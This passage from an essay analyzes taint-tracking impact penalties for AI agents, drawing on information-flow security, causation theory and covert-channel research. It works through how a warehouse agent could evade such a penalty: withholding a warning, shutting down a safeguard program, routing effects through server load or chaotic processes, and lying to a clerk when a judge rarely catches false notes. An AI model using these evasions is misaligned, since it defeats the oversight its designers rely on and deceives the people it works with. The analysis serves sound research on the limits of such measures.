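The theorem applies when a variable's label can change during the run, as it does in taint tracking. If every variable keeps its initial label, a monitor can be sound and accept more programs than a static analysis, as Russo and Sabelfeld showed in earlier work. But an impact penalty can't use fixed labels, because it has to detect which parts of the world become tainted.

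Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain the difficulty more generally. Some policies are conditions that each run meets or fails on its own, such as "never write to the network after reading a file". But noninterference requires protected outputs to be the same whatever the restricted party does, so whether one run is acceptable depends on the system's other runs. Clarkson and Schneider call a condition on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty.

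One of their examples is a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing unpredictably among the three. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it meets the policy that possible outputs be independent of secrets. A system that always outputs the secret bit violates that policy. But every run of the leaking system is also a possible run of the acceptable one, so nobody could tell them apart by checking runs one at a time.

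John McLean had reached a related conclusion in 1994 in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*. Computer scientists usually analyze conditions on single runs as combinations of safety, which means that nothing bad happens, and liveness, which means that something good eventually does. McLean showed that this scheme does not cover a family of security policies concerned with which runs are possible. He described these policies as closure conditions, which require that if a system has certain runs, it also has another run that combines parts of them.

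Two runs are enough to expose a violation in a deterministic program like the four-line example. Clarkson and Schneider prove that checking any policy of this kind amounts to checking an ordinary safety property of two copies of the system running side by side. Here one copy has a = 0 and ends with z = 1, and the other has a = 1 and ends with z = 0. Policies for systems that behave unpredictably can be harder to test. No finite set of partial runs can prove a violation of a policy in McLean's family, because the system might always have another run that supplies the missing match.

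A designer can run two copies of a program but can't duplicate a warehouse with its staff and suppliers. The alternative is to model what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, but taint tracking was supposed to make such modeling unnecessary.

### Accepting false alarms instead

A tracker can prevent these leaks, but it will also interfere with harmless programs. Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis*, enforced noninterference at run time without static analysis. Their no-sensitive-upgrade check halts any program that tries to write to an unmarked variable under a marked condition.

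In the four-line program, the check halts the run with a = 0 at `y := 0`, and the run with a = 1 finishes with z = 0. No run finishes with z = 1, so z no longer reveals a. An observer can still learn something from whether the program finishes, but the guarantee explicitly does not cover this leak.

The check also halts programs that leak nothing. In *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, Austin and Flanagan give the example of a function that changes y if a private condition holds, then always resets y to its original value. The result is always the same, but no-sensitive-upgrade halts the function at the conditional write. Their looser rule, permissive-upgrade, allows the write, labels y "partially leaked", and halts only if the program later uses y in a sensitive way, such as testing it in a condition. They prove that permissive-upgrade completes every run that no-sensitive-upgrade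 completes. It also completes the harmless function, but still halts the four-line program when that program tests y.

Both guarantees depend on being able to halt the program. Suppose a designer instead penalizes the write that no-sensitive-upgrade forbids and lets the program continue. An agent that wants z = 0 sets a to 1 and avoids the penalty, because that run contains no forbidden write. An agent that wants z = 1 is penalized once, for changing y. The agent therefore controls z again, and z is still unmarked. The original rule was sound because it made one of these two outcomes impossible, which a penalty doesn't do.

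Russo and Sabelfeld describe a hybrid monitor that also scans the skipped branch when the program branches on a tainted value, and marks every variable that branch could have changed. With a = 1, it marks y even though `y := 0` never ran. The program then tests a tainted y, so the monitor marks z too. With a = 0, y is already marked when the program tests it, so the monitor scans the skipped `z := 0` and marks z.

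The hybrid monitor also handles variants A and B correctly, because neither contains a branch on a marked value that could change z. It wrongly marks z in `if a = 0 then z := 1 else z := 1`, where z is 1 whatever the agent chooses. A larger obstacle for an impact penalty is that the monitor needs the code of the branch that didn't run. This code exists for a purchasing program but not for a clerk or a supplier, and a language model's code doesn't list what it might have done instead.

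### Production and dependence

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a cause must be physically connected to its effect. Phil Dowe's *Physical Causation* (2000) requires a connection. In his theory, a causal process is the history of an object that possesses a conserved quantity, such as energy or momentum, and objects interact causally when they exchange some of it. A ball that breaks a window meets the test because momentum passes from the ball to the glass. Taint tracking relies on a similar idea, with data in place of momentum.

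Omissions do not count as causes under Dowe's test. If a gardener forgets to water a plant and it dies, no energy passes from the gardener to the plant. Dowe calls such cases quasi-causation. He holds that the gardener did not strictly cause the death, but that we reasonably speak as if they had, because watering would have started a genuine causal process that kept the plant alive.

Ned Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) discusses a harder case, in which somebody does act. Suzy flies a bomber toward a target while Billy escorts her in a fighter. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot down Suzy, and she bombs the target. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, yet nothing passes from the shot to the target, which may be many miles away. Philosophers call this double prevention, because Billy prevents something that would have prevented the bombing.

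Hall concludes that the word "cause" covers two relations, production and dependence. One event produces another if it helps bring it about through a connected series of events. An event depends on another if it would not have happened without it. Suzy's flight produces the bombing. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but the shot does not produce it.

Both runs of the four-line program involve prevention. When the agent sets a to 0, `y := 0` runs and prevents `z := 0`. When the agent sets a to 1, it prevents `y := 0`. This is double prevention, because `y := 0` would have prevented `z := 0`. A taint tracker records production, at least approximately, while noninterference is about dependence. A similar limit on single runs applies to the bombing example. If the enemy pilot had been about to turn back anyway, Billy's shot and Suzy's flight would have looked the same, but the bombing would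 not have depended on the shot.

Jonathan Schaffer's *Causation by Disconnection* (2000) argues that double prevention is everywhere. In a common type of gun, pulling the trigger moves a catch that was holding back a spring, and the spring then drives the firing mechanism with stored energy that the finger didn't supply. A bullet through the heart kills by cutting off the oxygen that was keeping the brain alive. If causes had to be connected to their effects, pulling the trigger would not cause the death.

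Dowe can reply that quasi-causes matter as much as causes for practical purposes, including blame. That may be enough to defend his theory, but a penalty that counts only connected paths still misses quasi-causes. Software contains many arrangements like Schaffer's spring, such as queued jobs that wait for approval and payments that go out unless somebody cancels them.

Defining influence as dependence includes too much. If a plant dies because its gardener didn't water it, its death also depends on every neighbor's failure to water it. We single out the gardener because watering was the gardener's job. An agent omits countless actions at every moment, so a penalty on omissions would need some standard for what the agent should have done.

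### Withheld warnings and removed safeguards

Suppose the warehouse's purchasing program orders stock every Friday unless the clerk cancels the order. The agent is supposed to warn the clerk when the shelf is full, but it earns reward when extra stock arrives. One Friday the shelf is full and the agent stays silent. The order goes through and changes the order record, the supplier's account, the delivery schedule and the shelf. The agent has written nothing, so its recorded taint is zero and no penalty weight can deter it.

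A penalty with an inaction baseline would also miss a withheld warning, because an agent that does nothing sends no warning either, and the same order goes through. The omission counts as impact only if the designer compares it with a world in which the agent does its job. Withheld warnings are therefore a problem for many impact penalties, not just those based on taint tracking.

Removing a safeguard is different, because an inaction baseline does detect it. Suppose a spending limit is blocking the Friday order, and the agent turns the limit off by editing a setting. The purchasing program then places the order, using stock counts and prices that the agent never touched. The setting and the four variables that the order changes all differ from their values in the world where the agent does nothing, but a tracker that follows only explicit flows marks just the setting.

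So removing the safeguard is a tainted act, and the taint sometimes spreads to the effects that follow. If the purchasing program tests the setting before it orders, and the tracker marks variables assigned under tainted conditions, all five variables get marked. The agent then has no reason to prefer removing the safeguard to ordering directly.

This defense fails if no later program tests a tainted value. Suppose the safeguard is a separate program that cancels large orders, and the agent shuts it down. The purchasing program runs as before and reads nothing that the agent changed. The tracker therefore doesn't mark the order as tainted, although it does mark the stopped program.

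The penalty then counts only the removal of the safeguard, however much follows. If the cancelling program was holding back ten orders, each affecting four separate variables, placing them directly would leave 40 marks, while shutting the program down leaves one. That mark may also disappear before the penalty is calculated, because a nightly job that restores the standard configuration would overwrite it with clean data.

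A designer could deter the agent from removing any listed safeguard by giving each one a weight at least as large as the total weight of everything it holds back. But some things prevent changes by accident. For instance, a full disk might be stalling a queue of orders, and an agent that deletes old log files would release them all. The designer would have to know about the queue to realize that this routine cleanup deserved a heavy penalty.

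### How often this matters in ordinary software

Two studies of real programs give very different impressions of how common implicit flows are. For *Implicit Flows* (2008), King, Hicks and colleagues ran a static analysis on six pieces of Java security code: three methods of logging in to a server and three cryptographic functions. They labeled passwords and keys as secret, then checked by hand whether each alarm could indicate a real leak.

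| | Explicit flows | Implicit flows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 17 | 870 | 887 |
| True leaks | 17 | 145 | 162 |
| False alarms | 0 | 725 | 725 |

Implicit flows accounted for 89% of the true leaks and for every false alarm. Most of the implicit alarms, 845 of 870, came from places where a program might stop with an error after examining secret data. For example, a crash could reveal that a username exists. Many of these errors could never happen, but the analysis couldn't rule them out. The false-alarm rate was 85% for flows through errors and 30% for flows through ordinary conditions.

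King and colleagues chose programs because they expected implicit flows in them. A login routine, for example, has to reveal whether a password was right, and it does so by branching on the answer. The 89% figure therefore doesn't describe software in general.

Staicu and colleagues tracked flows in 56 JavaScript programs with known security problems as the programs ran. Explicit flows were by far the most common, and only five programs contained hidden implicit flows. Tracking explicit flows was enough to detect every case in which untrusted input reached a sensitive operation. Detecting some scripts that collected private information about users' browsers also required tracking observable implicit flows, but none of the known problems required tracking hidden ones.

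That result is less reassuring for a taint-based penalty than it looks, because it depends on what counts as a problem. In one program, an attacker's input determined whether certain constants were written to memory. Staicu and colleagues regard an alarm about such a flow as false, because an attacker who controls only whether a command runs, and not its content, can't inject malicious code. An impact penalty has to treat the same flow as real influence, because the warehouse agent may be able to achieve its goal by controlling only whether an order goes out, without changing its content.

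Most of the 56 programs were also not trying to evade anything. The scripts that needed implicit tracking came from the one group that Staicu and colleagues considered potentially malicious. The researchers expect attackers facing strong controls to use more sophisticated methods, possibly including hidden flows. An agent optimizing against a taint penalty would have a similar incentive, so it would probably use hidden flows more often than ordinary code does.

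### Measuring implicit influence in language-model agents

A language model has no visible branches for a tracker to inspect. An email can change which tool an agent uses even if none of the email's text appears in the tool call. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) calls this implicit control influence and defines it by comparing two runs.

Their sources are tools that return possibly hostile data, such as a web search, and their sinks are tools with important effects, such as sending email. Let Π be the actual run, in which a source returns some result at step $i$ and the agent calls a sink at step $j$. Let Π′ be the run in which neutral text replaces that result. The source has implicit control influence on the sink if none of its content is recognizable in the sink's arguments and

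$$\text{tool}_j \notin \Pi' \quad\text{or}\quad \text{args}_j^{\Pi'} \neq \text{args}_j^{\Pi}$$

The condition is that, without the source, the agent would not have called the sink or would have called it with different arguments. This tests for dependence in Hall's sense. Taken literally, it would also count differences due to chance, since a language model can act differently on two runs with identical input.

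The auditing system NeuroTaint works from the log of a completed run. It first looks for copied or paraphrased content from the source. If it finds none, it uses a language model to predict whether the agent would still have made the call without the source's result, instead of rerunning the agent. The model receives the original history and an altered one in which something like "No relevant information found" replaces that result. If the model predicts that the agent would not have made the call, NeuroTaint reports an implicit influence.

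Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios that they built across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, a source influences a sink. NeuroTaint detected 37 of the 40 cases that called for this counterfactual test (92.5%). FIDES, the labeling system built by Costa and colleagues, detected 42.5%. But FIDES also raised false alarms on 106 of the 200 scenarios with no influence, so its detections are weak evidence that it can recognize implicit influence. NeuroTaint raised 16 false alarms, mostly where the agent's output shared a topic with the source or could have come from the model's general knowledge.

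These results show that an auditor can often detect influence that leaves no copied data, at least when the scenarios are short and the influence is planted. But some of the implicit cases do leave a data trail. In the main example, a poisoned search result tells the agent to send its findings to an outside address, and that address appears in the agent's call. A tracker that matched web addresses could have found it.

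The method also replaces sources one at a time. If two emails each gave the agent sufficient reason to make a call, the agent would still make it with either email replaced, so the test would count neither as a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is a standard difficulty for theories that define causation as dependence.

To use NeuroTaint in an impact penalty, a designer would have to reverse its direction, because it estimates how outside data influenced the agent, while the penalty needs an estimate of how the agent influenced everything else. The judge would have to predict whether the clerk would have placed an order without the agent's note, or whether the Friday order would have gone through with the spending limit on. Predicting what the clerk would have done requires knowledge of the clerk, but predicting the outcome of the Friday order is easy if the judge has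 the purchasing program's code.

NeuroTaint would still miss withheld warnings, because it begins its analysis only when the agent calls a sink. If an email persuades the agent not to warn the clerk, the log contains no call to analyze. An auditor could find the omission only if they knew which warnings the agent should have sent.

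## Covert and side channels

Implicit flows run through a program's own variables, so a monitor that has the code can look for them. Programs that share a computer can also affect one another without sharing a variable. For example, when one uses the disk heavily, the others slow down. Security researchers have studied such routes since the early 1970s because a program can use them to leak secrets. An agent under a taint penalty could use them to affect other programs without being penalized.

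### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who uses somebody else's program, the service, to process private data. The customer can see when the service gives wrong answers, but usually won't notice if it passes the data to whoever owns the service. The confinement problem is how to run the service so that it can't send information to anyone except the customer.

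The customer can stop the service from sending messages or writing files that its owner can read. Other leaks are harder to stop. The owner has to see the bill, for instance, and the amount charged could encode a few bits. The service could also vary how hard it works the machine, and another program could observe the changes in speed. Lampson sorted all these routes into three categories:

- Storage channels are places in the operating system that the service can write to and an outsider can read.
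- Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are outputs that the service is supposed to produce.
- Covert channels, such as the load on the machine, are not meant to carry information at all.

Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson rejected it as impractical because even ordinary input and output involve the operating system. His weaker rule lets a confined program call other programs if they are also confined or if the customer trusts them not to leak. The operating system must be trusted, so its builders must list and block every channel through it. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Ordinary debugging doesn't help much either, since a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, as *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* points out.

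Later researchers widened the term. The US Department of Defense's 1985 security standard, known as the Orange Book, has a section called *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which applies the name to any channel that a process can exploit to transfer information against the system's security policy. In a covert storage channel, one process writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. In a covert timing channel, one process changes its use of the system so that another observes different response times. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) distinguishes the two by what the receiver gets. A storage channel gives different responses after the same delay, while a timing channel gives the same response after different delays. The paper calls a combination of the two a mixed channel.

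A side channel transmits information unintentionally. For example, the power a chip draws may reveal an encryption key. The same physical route becomes a covert channel when somebody uses it to send information on purpose.

This distinction matters less under a taint penalty, because training can reinforce an accident that increases reward. Suppose the warehouse agent runs a large stock report every Friday, and the server load delays the update that the purchasing program relies on. The purchasing program then orders too much because its figures are old. The tracker marks the report but not the order. If extra stock raises the agent's reward, training will strengthen the habit of running the report on Fridays.

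### How much a channel carries

Millen (1987) observed that the information-flow models of the time could show whether information flowed but not how fast. A one-bit taint mark has the same limitation. Millen turned to Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which measures a noisy channel by its capacity:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} \big[\,H(X) - H(X \mid Y)\,\big]$$

$H(X)$ is the receiver's uncertainty, in bits, about which symbol $X$ the sender chose. $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty left after the receiver observes the output $Y$. The difference is the information the receiver gains, and the sender maximizes it by choosing how often to use each symbol.

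Take a channel that carries a 0 or a 1 and flips it 11% of the time. The best the sender can do is use both symbols equally often, which makes $H(X)$ equal to 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

$$H(0.11) = -0.11\log_2 0.11 - 0.89\log_2 0.89 \approx 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50$$

so the capacity is about half a bit per use. With suitable coding, the sender can transmit a long message at nearly that rate with as few errors as it likes. A message of 1,000 bits would take a little over 2,000 uses.

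The Orange Book graded covert channels by bits per second. It classed rates above 100 as high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and a system is hard to call secure if it can leak information as fast as a common device outputs it. It accepted channels below 1 bit per second in most settings, since many were too deeply built into a system to remove easily. It also recommended that, wherever possible, administrators be able to audit channels that might exceed 1 bit in ten seconds. The guideline calls these rates bandwidths, but Moskowitz and Kang objected that the correct word is capacity, because bandwidth is a separate property of a continuous signal.

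If a sender used the 11% channel once every ten seconds, it would carry 0.05 bits per second. That is half the rate at which the Orange Book recommended auditing, but it adds up to 4,320 bits a day.

### Leaking a secret and causing an effect

Taint laundering and covert signaling both use routes missing from the official record. A covert channel works only if a receiver observes and decodes the signal, whereas taint laundering can produce its effect without a decoder. The purchasing program that ordered too much stock was doing what it always does when an update is late, so a designer who looked for an accomplice reading hidden messages would not find one.

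The sender is also different. In the security literature, it is usually a Trojan horse, an untrusted program that a malicious user has written or brought into the system. Its author can choose a code in advance and plant a matching receiver. In the warehouse, the sender is the agent that the designer wanted, and optimization finds the route without anyone planting a program or a receiver. An administrator who discovers a Trojan horse can delete it, but the designer wants to keep the agent and change its behavior.

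An impact penalty is meant to limit an agent's influence, whereas security measures are meant to protect secrets, so a covert or side channel can still do harm even if the agent has no access to secrets.

These differences make bits a poor unit for impact. One bit can decide whether an order goes out, and the order may be for a box of pens or a year's stock. A security analyst can reasonably count both as one bit leaked, but an impact measure has to account for the effects of each order.

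### The small message criterion

Capacity can mislead even about secrets, because it describes the long run. Moskowitz and Kang show this with a noiseless channel that gets slower with use. The first bit takes 1 tick of the clock, the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. After $n$ bits, $2^n - 1$ ticks have passed, so the capacity is

$$C = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{n}{2^n - 1} = 0$$

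The channel has zero capacity, but it still delivers 4 bits in 15 ticks without error. Another example from the same paper also has zero capacity, although it transmits 100 bits perfectly in the first tick and only noise afterwards.

They therefore proposed a *small message criterion* to use alongside capacity. For a given system, it specifies the length $n$, in bits, of a short message that the designer will tolerate leaking in time $\tau$ with a fidelity of $\rho$ percent. The designer can tighten the criterion for more sensitive secrets.

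An impact penalty needs at least this much, and it must also account for the size of the effect that depends on the message. Suppose an agent can influence whether a large order goes out, but the route is so noisy that 45% of the time the outcome is the opposite of what the agent chose. The channel's capacity is $1 - H(0.45)$, or about 0.007 bits per use. However, the agent's choice still changes the probability of the order from 45% to 55%, so if the order affects 1,000 variables, the choice changes the expected number of affected variables by 100.

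If a channel flips the agent's signal with probability $f$, the agent's choice changes the probability of the outcome by $1 - 2f$. As $f$ approaches one half, the channel's capacity shrinks roughly with the square of $1 - 2f$, so it falls much faster than the agent's influence. At $f = 0.11$, the channel has a capacity of half a bit, and the agent's choice changes the probability of the outcome by 78 percentage points.

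| Chance of a flip | Capacity per use | Change in the outcome's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 100 points |
| 0.11 | 0.50 bits | 78 points |
| 0.45 | 0.007 bits | 10 points |
| 0.50 | 0 bits | 0 points |

### Influence that a correlation test misses

The last row of the table is safe if nobody can predict the flips, but the agent's choice still determines the outcome in a sense. Let A be the agent's choice, R the result of a fair coin toss, and Y = A xor R, so Y is 1 when A and R differ and 0 when they match.

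| | R = 0 | R = 1 | Chance that Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Y is statistically independent of A, since it is 1 half the time whatever the agent does. An auditor who recorded A and Y over a million runs would find no correlation, because the coin masks the agent's influence. Yet in every run, changing A would have changed Y. *Towards Definition of Higher Order Causality in Complex Systems* (2024) uses the xor of two fair coins as its example of a purely joint cause, and suggests representing such causes with hypergraphs, in which one edge can link several nodes.

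Taint tracking handles this case correctly. Y is computed from a tainted input, so the logical-or rule marks it as tainted. This is an advantage over any audit that looks for statistical traces of the agent, but only if the mixing happens in software that the tracker covers.

A designer who wants to measure the influence can simulate interventions. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, start from the way hydrologists follow water through a river, by adding a dye and looking for it downstream. Taint works much like the dye. But flows of water add up and flows of information don't, so Ay and Polani instead calculate what would happen if somebody set variables by force. They write $\hat a$ for a value set in this way. In the coin example, where A doesn't depend on R, their information flow from A to Y with R imposed is

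$$I(A \to Y \mid \hat R) = \sum_{r} p(r) \sum_{a} p(a) \sum_{y} p(y \mid \hat a, \hat r)\,\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid \hat a, \hat r)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\, p(y \mid \hat a', \hat r)}$$

Suppose the agent chooses 0 and 1 equally often. Setting both A and R determines Y, so the numerator is 1 for the value that occurs. The denominator averages over both choices and equals 1/2. The ratio is 2, and its base-2 logarithm gives a flow of 1 bit. If only A is set, the numerator and denominator are both 1/2, so the flow is 0 and the measure misses the influence, just as the correlation test does.

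The designer has to choose carefully which variables to hold fixed. In one of Ay and Polani's examples, two nodes copy a coin toss W, and Z is the xor of the copies. The copies always agree, so Z is always 0 and changing W never changes it. But if the calculation holds one of the copies fixed, the flow from W to Z is 1 bit. A taint tracker would also wrongly mark Z. One way to get both cases right is to hold fixed only background conditions that the agent can't affect, such as R but not a copy of W.

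The formula also gives 0 if the agent always makes the same choice, because there is no variation to measure. Trained agents are often that predictable. A penalty based on information flow would have to use a fixed probability distribution over possible actions instead of the agent's actual behavior.

Researchers still disagree about the right measure. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) argues that information flow fails some natural requirements even on graphs of three nodes or fewer. It proposes corrupting the arrow from cause to effect and measuring how much the joint distribution changes. In the masking case, that change is 1 bit, the same as the information flow, if the corruption replaces A with an independent coin toss. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2021) proposes a different version of mutual information, designed to satisfy a causal chain rule.

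Whether this influence is dangerous depends on what the agent knows. If it can't predict R, it changes Y in every run but can't control which value Y takes. If it learns R before acting, it can choose A to make Y whatever it wants. When it always wants Y = 1, Y is constant and so still uncorrelated with A. An auditor could detect this control by comparing the agent's world with one where the agent does nothing, in which Y is 1 only half the time.

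### Butterfly effects

Chaotic systems such as the weather work like the coin. Tiny changes alter what happens later, but usually nobody can predict how. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who works on side effects, discussed this online in relation to whitelisting, an impact measure that penalizes changes outside an approved list. She worried that the measure does not penalize butterfly effects that are too difficult to model, which gives the agent an incentive to send its impact through them. A taint penalty has the same gap, since no tracker follows influence through the air.

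Not everyone would want to penalize these effects. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describe an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly for that reason, and Alice wins. They argue that the breakfast should still count as low impact, because many small events could have swung the result.

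Armstrong and Levinstein's proposed penalty compares the AI's own estimates of each outcome's probability if the AI is on and if it never starts. An AI that can't predict how apricots will affect the voter assigns nearly the same probability to an Alice victory either way, so it incurs almost no penalty. An AI that could predict the effect would assign different probabilities and be penalized for the difference. Armstrong and Levinstein note that this helps to separate inadvertent effects from deliberate ones.

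On the podcast AXRP (2021), the host Daniel Filan similarly contrasted a butterfly that changes the world's weather by flapping its wings with somebody who deliberately steers a hurricane into a major city. He asked whether an impact measure could treat them differently without referring to what humans want. Krakovna thought a useful measure probably couldn't be independent of human values. Predictability explains part of the difference, since the butterfly can't choose where the storm goes, but not all of it, because an agent might also foresee a change that nobody minds.

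The danger arises when the agent predicts better than the penalty does. Under Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, the two use the same predictions, so the penalty covers whatever control the agent knows it has, unless the agent can alter the part of itself that makes the estimates. A taint tracker makes no predictions, so once the agent can forecast a chaotic process outside the tracker's rules, it can use that process without penalty.

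To see how accurate the forecast would have to be, suppose some chaotic process in the warehouse, such as the sequence in which a busy server handles jobs, determines whether an automatic order goes out. The agent believes with probability $q$ that the order won't go out. It can nudge the process, which reverses the outcome and leaves one tainted variable. As before, stock is worth 10 and a direct order taints four variables.

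| Action | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Order directly | 10 − 4λ |
| Nudge the process | 10$q$ − λ |
| Do nothing | 10(1 − $q$) |

The nudge beats the direct order when λ is above 10(1 − $q$)/3, and it beats doing nothing when λ is below 10(2$q$ − 1). Both conditions can hold only if $q$ is greater than 4/7, or about 57%. At 55% the agent never nudges. At 60% it nudges when λ is between 1.33 and 2, and at 90% when λ is between 1/3 and 8. If the nudge leaves no taint, any forecast better than chance will do once λ is high enough.

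Meteorologists have long held that specific weather can be usefully forecast only about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged this limit using GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. They adjusted the starting conditions of forecasts for 2020 until the results matched what had happened. The adjustments reduced error at ten days by 86% on average, and the forecasts kept some skill to at least 33 days.

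Vonich and Hakim used the known outcome to find the starting conditions. It would be alarming if an agent could find them in advance, but whether anyone can do so in real time is an open question. In a second model, Pangu-Weather, the adjusted conditions reduced error by only 21% at best, so part of the improvement came from correcting GraphCast's own errors. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, found that none of the AI models they tested reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no sign of a limit to prediction, and in others the limit came only from numerical noise. A long forecast in a model without a proper butterfly effect is therefore weak evidence about the real atmosphere.

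An agent might not need long forecasts, though, if it can act repeatedly. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, simulated a cyclone and a controller with imperfect observations of it. Each hour for 72 hours, the controller ran 100 one-hour forecasts, estimated which small change would weaken the storm, and removed water vapor near the sea surface. Most versions of the controller succeeded, including some that acted on only a few places at a time, but the version that intervened most sparingly failed. Sawada and colleagues suggest that each intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometers, whereas an earlier study of cooling the ocean surface called for about 100,000.

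The controller made sizable changes, removing about 0.5 grams of water vapor per kilogram of air, roughly what cutting surface evaporation by 25–50% would achieve. The storm was idealized, and the controller forecast it with the same model that generated it. Still, the experiment shows that short forecasts and frequent corrections can replace the long-range prediction that chaos rules out. This approach seems much more practical in a computer network than in the atmosphere, because an agent there can observe a queue, act and observe again within a second.

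### Which defenses carry over

Moskowitz and Kang believed that designers could never completely eliminate covert channels from practical high-security systems. The security field has therefore spent much of its effort on finding channels and making them less useful.

Listing shared resources is the covert-channel method that applies best to taint penalties. An analyst makes a table of everything that one program can alter and another can observe, such as disk space, locks and processor time. The designer of a taint penalty can use the same table to add propagation rules. If the tracker treats server load as a variable that the agent writes and the purchasing program reads, it will mark the order that followed the Friday report. However, the load affects every program on the server, so this rule would soon mark almost everything. Giving the agent its own server would remove the channel without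 spreading taint. The table also covers only the computer, so it omits the clerk who reads the agent's messages.

Adding noise limits influence less effectively than it protects secrets. Even at a 45% flip rate, where almost no information gets through, the agent keeps a tenth of its original influence over the order. The order is also wrong 45% of the time, which is a large side effect. Moskowitz and Kang calculated a similar disruption for a database in which every user must approve an update. Random refusals obscure a covert signal, but they also cancel legitimate updates. With 15 users, each refusing 10% of the time, an update takes about 5 attempts on average. At 30%, it takes about 211. If the agent can predict the noise, the noise doesn't reduce its influence at all.

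Under Lampson's stricter rule, the customer determines everything that the service puts into a legitimate or covert channel. The operating system enforces this by, for example, slowing the service down or adding unnecessary disk activity. Similarly, a designer can release an agent's outputs on a fixed schedule and reserve a constant share of the processor for it, used or not, so that timing and load no longer depend on the agent's choices. This removes the agent's influence through timing and load instead of hiding it, so it is worth the lost performance wherever the designer can apply it.

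Moskowitz and Kang's *pump* sits between a low-security sender and a high-security receiver. It stores each message and confirms delivery after a partly random delay based on the receiver's recent response times. The delay makes it hard for the receiver to signal even a very short message back quickly, and it has little effect on performance when the two sides work at similar speeds. A similar buffer could weaken an agent's control over timing, but it would pass on the content of every message unchanged.

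Limiting the rate of a channel restricts how often an agent can use it to influence things. This should help most against steering by repeated correction, because an agent that can act only once a day can't control a process that becomes unpredictable within an hour. A rate limit doesn't reduce the size of each effect, so one action a day would still be enough for the warehouse agent to shut down the program that was holding back ten large orders.

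## Effects routed through people and other agents

The warehouse agent can use the clerk to avoid taint because the tracker has no rule for people. A designer could add one, but would first have to decide whether an order still counts as the agent's effect after the clerk has read the agent's note and chosen to act on it. The same question comes up when the second party is another AI agent, including one the first agent built.

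### Three possible rules

A designer could pass taint through every decision that a tainted input may have affected, or through none. A compromise is to pass it only when the agent influenced the decision improperly, for instance by lying.

Three cases show how the rules differ. In the first, the agent leaves the clerk a note that gives the true stock level and suggests an order. In the second, it leaves a note in which it falsely claims that the shelf is empty. The clerk places the order in both cases. In the third, the agent earns its reward by sending the clerk a daily stock report. The clerk reads the report and then places three routine orders that the clerk would have placed anyway. Each order affects four variables.

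| Rule | Taint from honest note | Taint from false note | Taint from report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taint always passes | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| Taint never passes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Taint passes only after improper influence | 1 | 5 | 1 |

If taint always passes through the clerk, the agent has no reason to prefer a note to a direct order. But it is also penalized for the 12 variables in the clerk's routine orders. It can avoid this by switching off the clerk's access to the purchasing system before sending the report. Only the report and the access setting then carry taint, so the penalty falls from 13λ to 2λ. The agent has actually disrupted 14 variables, but the 12 that the routine orders would have changed carry no taint, because the tracker doesn't mark orders that never happen.

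If taint never passes through the clerk, the agent has no reason to interfere with the clerk's orders, but it places its own orders through the clerk whenever λ is between 1/3 and 9.

Under the improper-influence rule, the honest note incurs just as small a penalty, so the agent still prefers it to a direct order over the same range. The penalty now limits how much the agent changes without somebody's free agreement, rather than how much it changes overall. Many designers might accept that, since an honest proposal to a person who can refuse it looks like ordinary human oversight. But if the clerk agrees to everything, the rule doesn't limit what the agent can bring about with honest notes.

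The rule also needs a judge who can recognize improper influence. Suppose an honest note persuades the clerk two times out of three, a false one always works, and the judge catches half of the false ones. The expected scores are 10 − 4λ for ordering directly, 6 − λ for the honest note and 9 − 3λ for the false note. The agent lies when λ is between 1 and 1.5, and sends the honest note when λ is between 1.5 and 6. If the judge catches only a tenth of false notes, lying scores 9 − 1.4λ and is the best choice when λ is between about 0.4 and 6.4, and the honest note is never best.

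### Turner's three counterfactuals

In 2018, the AI researcher Alex Turner analyzed whether to penalize an agent for other people's decisions. He had earlier proposed whitelisting, and had noticed that it could make an agent *clingy*. A clingy agent stops both itself and everyone else from having certain effects.

Turner illustrated the difficulty with a small forest fire in California. A person might light it, deliberately persuade someone else to light it, accidentally incite someone to light it, or set off a long chain of events that ends with someone lighting it. Taken literally, these cases are alike because the fire happens only if the first person acts. An agent that counted them all as its own effects would have reason to control everyone who might react to it.

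To separate the agent's effects from other people's, Turner considered a human H and a machine M acting in a shared world. He generously assumed that M can identify every other agent, predict them all perfectly and list the side effects of any course of action.

In the one-off case, M makes a single choice. It pays for

$$\text{effects}(\pi_H, \pi_M) - \text{effects}(\pi_H, \varnothing)$$

where $\pi_H$ and $\pi_M$ are the policies of the human and the machine, ∅ means that the machine does nothing, and the minus sign removes effects that would have happened anyway. This is the familiar inaction baseline. In the warehouse it charges the agent for all five variables that the note changes, since the clerk would not have ordered without it.

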